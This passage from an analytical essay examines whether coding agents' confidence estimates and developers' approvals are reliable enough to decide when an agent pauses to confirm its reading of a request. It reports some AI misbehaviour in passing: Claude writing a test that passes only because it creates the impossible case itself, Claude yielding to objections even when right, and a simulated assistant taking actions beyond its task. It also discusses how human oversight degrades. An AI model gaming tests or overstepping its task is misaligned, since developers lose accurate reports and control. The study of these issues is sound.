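The extra estimate may also make the agent worse at its main task. Average success across all the models and benchmarks was 28.6% when the agent reported one confidence figure and 27.0% with the two-number design. Matsnev found that some agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete. But the effect wasn't consistent. On one set of website tasks, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32% to 19%, while DeepSeek's rose from 2% to 13%.

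These results measure whether an agent notices missing details, not whether it interprets the request correctly. Matsnev also scored the decision to stop without checking how often the agent misread requests at an uncertainty of 0.7.

In question-answering tests, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked directly, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity otherwise. This supports asking a coding agent separately whether a request is ambiguous. The paper also found that models given retrieved background text were less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A coding agent that has just read many files might likewise stop flagging ambiguity, so it should be asked again after its search.

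*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes a test that comes closer to measuring understanding but doesn't involve stated confidence. It gives a model some prompts that express the same intent in different words and others that express different intents. A model that understands should change its response when the intent changes, but not when only the wording does. However, a model that consistently took "paginate" to mean infinite scroll would also look stable, even if most users meant something else.

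None of these experiments compares an agent's confidence in its reading with what the user meant. The proposed trial of checkpoints, in which developers privately note what they want, could make this comparison if the agent also stated the probability that its reading is right. The main difficulty would be collecting enough misreadings. If agents misread one request in ten, 300 requests would yield only about 30 misreadings, and the confidence interval for AUROC would be wide.

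### What a wrong number does to the decision

In the earlier example, a misreading wastes 40 minutes, a check takes three, and developers notice 70% of wrong readings. If an agent states 95% confidence, the chance of a misreading appears to be 5%, so a check would seem to save an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × 40 = 1.4 minutes. That is less than the three minutes the check takes, so under the rule the agent starts without one. But if its readings are right only 70% of the time when it states 95%, the agent is skipping a check that would save an average of 0.3 × 0.7 × 40 = 8.4 minutes, almost three times as long as the check takes.

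Correcting the number to 70% would fix this decision, but it wouldn't show which of the agent's readings are wrong. How much that matters depends on how common misreadings are. The table gives the total time lost over 100 such requests, including time spent on checks.

| When the agent asks | 30 of 100 misread | 5 of 100 misread |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Every time | 660 minutes | 360 minutes |
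| Only when it has misread the request | 450 minutes | 75 minutes |

If the agent misreads 30 of 100 requests, most of the possible time saving comes from knowing that rate and asking every time. Asking only about the misread requests would save another 210 minutes. If it misreads only five, asking every time takes longer than never asking, and a checkpoint saves time only if the agent can pick out the requests it is likely to have misread.

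Weak discrimination may not be enough in the second case. Suppose low confidence marks half of the misread requests and 30% of the understood ones, for an AUROC of 0.60. The agent would make about 31 checks, which would take 93 minutes and save 70. If low confidence marked only 10% of the understood requests, the AUROC would be 0.70, and the checks would take 36 minutes to save the same 70. Another score with an AUROC of 0.60 might still save time overall if its lowest values were especially reliable, but results like those of Kaddour and colleagues leave little margin.

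### Methods for improving the estimate

Some of the main methods below correct the overall level of stated confidence, and others help separate right cases from wrong ones. Except for the comparison of sampled solutions, their results are about task success, so any benefit for judging the agent's reading of a request is still a guess.

| Method | Effect on calibration | Effect on discrimination |
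|---|---|---|
| Adjusting scores to past outcomes | Large improvement | None |
| Looking for faults first | Improvement | None for GPT; possible improvement for Gemini and Claude |
| Comparing sampled solutions | Not measured here | Some signal, but many false alarms |
| Reading the model's internal states | Mixed | Clear improvement over word probabilities |
| Training on outcomes | Large improvement | Modest improvement |

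#### Adjusting scores to past outcomes

The simplest repair is to record what the agent states and how often it turns out to be right. If it has been right 70% of the time when it stated 95%, the harness can replace 95% with 70%. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve. It turns a score *s* into

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × *s* + *b*))

and chooses *a* and *b* to fit past outcomes. As long as *a* is positive, a higher original score always gives a higher adjusted one. The order of the cases doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't change either.

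Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT's post-task estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, but AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the scaling doesn't change how the estimates are ranked. A team can use the scaled estimates to judge whether an agent is right often enough to skip most checks, but they can't help much with choosing which requests to check. The scaling may also stop working when the team changes models or starts giving the agent a different kind of request.

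#### Looking for faults first

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, instructions to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate of a patch's chance of success. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successful patches (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those two models seemed to find real problems, although the differences between successes and failures were not statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that failed. The bug-finding review gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

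The extra scrutiny raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The equivalent instruction at a checkpoint would be for the agent to look for another possible meaning of the request before giving its confidence estimate. That might produce a useful alternative reading even if it didn't improve the estimate, but the study didn't test it.

#### Comparing sampled solutions

ClarifyGPT relies on differences between sampled programs, not on the model's stated confidence. A checkpoint could turn those differences into a probability. If six of ten drafts used infinite scroll and four used numbered pages, the agent would assign infinite scroll a probability of 60%.

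This number measures confidence in the reading, at least when the drafts differ because they interpret the request differently. Bugs can also cause differences, as ClarifyGPT's many useless questions suggest. It is harder to detect the opposite error, where the drafts agree even though the request is ambiguous. If all ten drafts use infinite scroll, the estimate is 100%, even if half of developers who ask for pagination want numbered pages.

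Matsnev describes a related method that generates several clarified versions of a request and combines the results, to separate uncertainty about the request from other uncertainty. For the pagination request, one version might ask for scrolling and another for a Next button. If each version consistently produces the same program, but different versions produce different programs, the uncertainty comes from the request. He rules out repeated sampling for his own agents because it multiplies the computation at every step. That objection is weaker for a checkpoint, which needs the sampling only once per request, though building ten drafts of a large change would still take a lot of computation.

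#### Reading the model's internal states

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, may contain information that its stated confidence does not. Mammen and colleagues recorded these activations when an agent chose an action, averaged them over each attempt and reduced the result to 64 numbers. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the attempt had succeeded.

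The tests covered three small open-weight models on command-line, database and Python tasks. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for scores based on word probabilities. In the command-line case where the word-probability score was almost perfectly calibrated but had no discrimination, the probe raised AUROC from 0.48 to 0.65, while ECE rose from 0.006 to 0.042. This is the opposite of Platt scaling, because calibration got slightly worse while discrimination improved.

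The probe used the whole attempt, so these results don't show that it could predict success before the first edit. The study also didn't compare the probe with the models' stated confidence. A developer who uses a closed model through a company's service usually can't see its activations, so only the company could add such a probe.

#### Training on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state the chance that its current attempt would succeed. After each attempt, the training gave every step a reward based on

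1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the true chance of success is 20%. Stating 90% earns 0.35 on average, and stating 20% earns 0.84. This part of the reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

On household tasks in a text-based simulator, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara attributes much of this to the model learning that it usually failed, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Discrimination improved less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A model trained only to give its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. The task success rate barely changed.

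The model improved mainly at telling different tasks apart. On this benchmark, it didn't get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Telling tasks apart is more useful for a checkpoint, because the agent has to decide which requests to confirm before it attempts them. The gain was already present at the first step. Before training, in one test where the model always chose its most likely output, it stated exactly 50% confidence at that step on all 64 tasks. After training, its AUROC at that step was between 0.64 and 0.70.

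To apply this training to readings, or to adjust an agent's scores, a team would need to know which past readings were right. It could use developers' answers at checkpoints, counting confirmations as right and corrections as wrong. But if an agent misreads 10 requests in 100 and developers notice only seven of the errors, the records would show 93 right readings, and the agent would learn to state 93% confidence when the true figure was 90%. A conditional checkpoint would also collect no answers on requests where the agent was confident. To find out how often the agent is confidently wrong, the team would have to ask developers to check a random sample of those requests too.

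## Whether the user's approval can be relied on

A developer's approval is good evidence that the agent read the request correctly only if the developer would have rejected a wrong reading. Suppose the agent reads 90% of requests correctly and the developer approves every correct reading. If the developer rejects 70% of the wrong ones, approval raises the chance that the reading is right from 90% to 97%. If they reject 30%, it raises the chance to 93%. If they approve everything, the chance stays at 90%.

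An approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people check. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but if 97% of the commands are harmless, someone who examined every one would approve the same share. To measure how often people catch errors, researchers have to know which items are wrong. None of the studies described here measured this for an agent's reading of a developer's own request, so the evidence comes from permission prompts, code review and everyday tasks.

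### How a wrong reading gets a yes

Some users only skim the permission requests that coding agents show them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third check the file a request names. At a checkpoint for the customer export, a user who checked only the file would notice if it was the wrong one but miss a sentence about dropping the older of two delivery addresses.

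A user can read every word of a vague statement and still not notice that the agent means something different by it. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of "Prioritize VIP traffic", which may mean one thing to a networking team and another to a billing team. If an agent replied that it would give VIP traffic priority, both teams would approve, and one of them would get the wrong system.

Other readings are clear, but the user can't foresee their consequences. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (2026), the developer Roland Leth describes an app for which Claude proposed storing the user's categories in the settings. He asked what would happen with two devices and learned that the categories wouldn't sync. He knew to ask because he had built syncing apps before. A less experienced developer would probably have approved the proposal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your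 Files* (2026) identifies a related problem in 31 of 290 incident reports, where the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Finally, the user may not have decided everything the agent needs to know. A developer might sincerely confirm that every request to a server must be encrypted and that the server must respond within a strict time limit, without having considered which matters more if the two conflict. The agent would still not know which requirement to put first.

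If users read more closely, that would prevent only the failures caused by skimming. For the other failures, the agent has to instead show the user an example that distinguishes the possible meanings, a consequence they will recognise ("your categories won't appear on your other phone"), or a rough version to try.

A mistaken yes can also make an error harder to find later. Leth and Claude designed handling for a situation that his app's screens made impossible, and did so three times in different forms. Claude wrote a test that passed because it created the impossible situation itself. Once Leth had accepted that the situation could occur, he and Claude both treated it as settled, and he fixed the problem only by going back to before he first agreed.

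### Careful reviewers also approve without looking

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved agent actions without close review. It covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. A team therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully will also be careful at a checkpoint.

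Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that warning developers about misreadings would make them check more closely, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

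In the survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before acting, but they didn't test whether people would read the confirmation.

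These figures come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, because the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific. They are also self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. Developers can often judge a command from experience with similar ones, but the agent's reading of a new request is different each time, so developers have more reason to check it.

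Users' approval may be more reliable when they have something concrete to inspect. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of code changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. These developers may just be more careful, but the pattern fits the case for including an example in the checkpoint message.

### What repetition does to attention

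Doubts about whether users' approval is reliable predate coding agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises earlier research in which few users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar. It also notes that the effect of a warning depends strongly on its design. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, in which warnings that changed their appearance reduced habituation, the tendency to respond less to something as it repeats.

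A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

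Developers would probably do better at a checkpoint than those numbers suggest. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them no harm. Anthropic used the result to support a change to its own product, and it doesn't explain in its announcement how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, people who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

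Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but it couldn't replace the developer at a checkpoint, because it can't detect that the user wanted numbered pages.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is encouraging, because a checkpoint resembles a plan more than a command. However, the figure doesn't show how many bad plans users approved, or how many they rejected because the agent had misread the request. Users also see plans far less often than permission prompts, and a checkpoint on every request would lose that advantage.

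#### Reviewers over several months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. They divided each person's reviews into ten chronological stages. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

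Approval may have risen because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, and the submissions didn't get smaller. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The researchers favour habituation because comments fell as approvals rose, but good code also needs fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish justified trust from carelessness.

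#### Fewer prompts may not be enough

An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives reason to doubt that people check each prompt better when they see fewer of them, as they should if repetition is the problem. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the task called for, such as buying a lounge pass at the airport.

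| How the assistant got permission | Prompts per person | Prompted extra actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People with fewer prompts did not refuse more of the extra actions. The session was short, though, so they had little time to form habits, and the three designs differed in more than the number of prompts. Some people may also have welcomed the extra help. Of those who approved every action themselves, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They seem to have judged whether an action was acceptable, which is easier than remembering whether they had asked for it. Developers at a checkpoint could do the same and approve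 a sensible feature they never requested.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so developers' satisfaction with a checkpoint would be poor evidence that it catches mistakes.

### Whether showing confidence helps

If the agent states low confidence in a specific point, such as "I am 55% sure about the scrolling", the developer may go to the sentence that needs checking. A high overall figure, such as "Confidence: 97%", may persuade them not to read the message. These predictions are based on how people respond to other cues, since none of the studies above showed people a confidence figure.

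Users seem to pay more attention when they see signs of trouble. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. But 31.8% watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Leth complains that a plan presents considered choices and arbitrary ones in the same tone, so he can't tell where to look. A low confidence figure beside one assumption would fix that, but high figures beside everything would make the tone even more uniform.

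Showing the agent's confidence figure helps overall only if the agent gives low confidence on enough of its misreadings. Suppose developers notice 70% of misreadings when the message has no figure, 90% when it shows a low one and 30% when it shows a high one. Out of ten misreadings, they catch seven without the figure. If the agent gives low confidence on five of the ten, they catch 4.5 of those and 1.5 of the others, or six in all, which is fewer than without the figure. The figure helps only if the agent gives low confidence on at least seven. These detection rates are invented, but agents' estimates of their own success separate right from wrong so weakly that there is a real risk of developers catching fewer misreadings with the figure than without it.

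A safer design would leave the agent's overall confidence figure out of the message and mark the part of its reading it is least sure of, even when it is fairly sure of everything. Developers would then always have a place to start checking and never see a number that makes checking seem unnecessary. The harness could still use the overall figure to decide whether to stop. Showing the figure is less risky with a conditional checkpoint, because developers would see few high ones.

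Showing users the agent's reasoning as well probably wouldn't solve the problem. In the same survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading it because of time, fatigue or too much information. Pu and colleagues also cite a study by Fernandes and colleagues, which found that long reasoning traces could make people perform worse and misjudge how well they were doing.

### Making people think before they approve

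A yes-or-no question lets the developer agree without forming a view. Pu and colleagues summarise research in which deliberate slowdowns encouraged people to reflect and rely less on automation. But a plain delay would also hold up developers who had already checked the agent's reading, so it makes more sense to use the extra time for a question that developers can't answer by habit.

#### Choosing between readings

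The agent could offer infinite scroll and numbered pages side by side without recommending either. A developer who cares about the difference then has to compare them, but one who doesn't read the message may pick at random. If the agent's own guess is right 90% of the time, approving it without reading is also right 90% of the time, while a random pick between two options is right at most half the time. The agent should offer this choice only when neither reading is clearly more likely, and include an option such as "either is fine".

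The studies here didn't measure how much offering users a choice helps them detect a misreading. The closest evidence comes from Sidecar, which helped participants notice gaps in their own instructions but took more mental effort. They welcomed the extra thinking about their task but disliked working out what a suggestion meant, especially when it concerned something several steps ahead. A choice at a checkpoint should therefore concern the work the agent is about to start.

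#### Predicting the result

The agent could describe Ana Ruiz's two rows and ask what the exported file should contain, without proposing an answer. In the TiCoder study, this kind of question exposed misunderstandings that approval might have hidden, but some participants gave wrong outputs. Developers may predict the output more accurately when the request is their own. The agent should still treat a surprising answer as a reason to ask again, since the developer may have made a mistake.

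#### Answering before seeing the agent's view

Before the agent reveals its reading, the developer could also write a sentence describing the result they expect. The agent would compare the two and raise only the differences. This prevents the agent's wording from influencing the developer, but it takes more effort, and a hurried developer may repeat the vague phrase from the original request.

Yan's experiment suggests that people may avoid committing in advance. Before the simulated day began, one group set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the extra actions the assistant asked about. A question about one concrete result might work better than a general rule, because it leaves less room to postpone the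 decision.

### What a lower detection rate does to the decision

Under the rule for deciding when to ask, a three-minute check is worthwhile only if the chance that the agent has read the request correctly is below a threshold. The table shows how that threshold falls as developers notice fewer misreadings. The 5% column uses the figure for Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

| Time a misreading would waste | Notice 70% | Notice 30% | Notice 5% |
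|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.57 | Never ask | Never ask |
| 40 minutes | 0.89 | 0.75 | Never ask |
| 120 minutes | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 480 minutes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

With a 40-minute loss, a fall in the detection rate from 0.7 to 0.3 lowers the threshold from 0.89 to 0.75. An agent that is 80% likely to be right should therefore ask an attentive developer but go ahead without asking an inattentive one. It skips the check with the inattentive developer because the check would take more time than it saves, not because the project is any safer.

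Frequent checks could cause that fall. If an agent misreads one request in 20, an unconditional checkpoint shows the developer 19 correct readings for every wrong one. Approving without reading usually turns out fine, which encourages the developer to do it again. Some will look for a way to avoid the stops. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission prompts or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands.

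Developers can therefore catch more mistakes when the agent asks less often. Suppose an agent misreads 10 of 100 requests. An unconditional checkpoint stops on all 100, and developers who are tired of it notice 30% of the errors, or three. A conditional checkpoint with a weak confidence score stops on five of the misread requests and 27 of the others. If developers stay alert enough to notice 70% of the errors they are shown, they catch 3.5. At three minutes a check, the unconditional checkpoint takes 300 minutes and the conditional one takes 96. The conditional checkpoint catches more errors only if fewer stops make people more attentive, which Yan's results leave in doubt.

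A slower check can also be better. Suppose that asking the developer to predict a result lengthens the check from three minutes to five but raises the detection rate from 0.3 back to 0.7. If an undetected misreading wastes 40 minutes and the agent has an 80% chance of reading the request correctly, the ordinary check saves 2.4 minutes on average and the slower one saves 5.6. Only the slower check saves more time than it takes, by 0.6 minutes.

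### Why approvals mislead the agent

If a team calibrates the agent by counting each approval as a correct reading, every misreading that developers miss inflates the agent's confidence, and tired developers miss more. Suppose the agent misreads 10 of 100 requests. If developers notice three of the errors, the team records 97 correct readings. If they notice only one, the team records 99, and the agent appears to have improved only because developers caught fewer errors.

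A conditional checkpoint can keep an overconfident agent overconfident. The higher the agent's stated confidence, the less often it stops, so developers have fewer chances to correct it. Fewer stops might also make developers more attentive, which would counter this effect, but only for the requests the agent still shows them.

The bias will vary with the kind of misreading. Developers are likely to notice a missing Next button and less likely to notice that a setting won't sync between devices. An agent that learns from their corrections would become cautious about page layout and overconfident about storage.

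Salerno and colleagues warn against a similar mistake with permissions, arguing that a repeated "allow" shouldn't by itself count as a wish for a tool to decide the same way in future. Some tools use past approvals to predict what a person will allow, but a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

Corrections can be wrong too. In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve each action refused about 6% of the actions their task required. A developer can likewise reject a correct reading, and Leth finds that Claude usually gives way when he objects, even when it was right. His rule is that Claude may change its position only if it can name the reason. At a checkpoint, the developer decides what they want, but the agent should point out when a correction conflicts with the request or the code.

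A team can estimate the bias by measuring how often developers notice a wrong reading. It could occasionally show a deliberately wrong reading and record whether the developer objects, as long as the harness never acts on that reading. Anthropic took the same precaution by changing only the text its testers saw. If developers notice 30% of the planted errors and correct 3% of ordinary readings, the true rate of misreading is about 3% / 0.3, or 10%. The estimate is sensitive to the detection rate, and would be 15% if developers noticed only 20% of the planted errors. It assumes that developers catch real misreadings as often as planted ones, and that they rarely reject correct readings.
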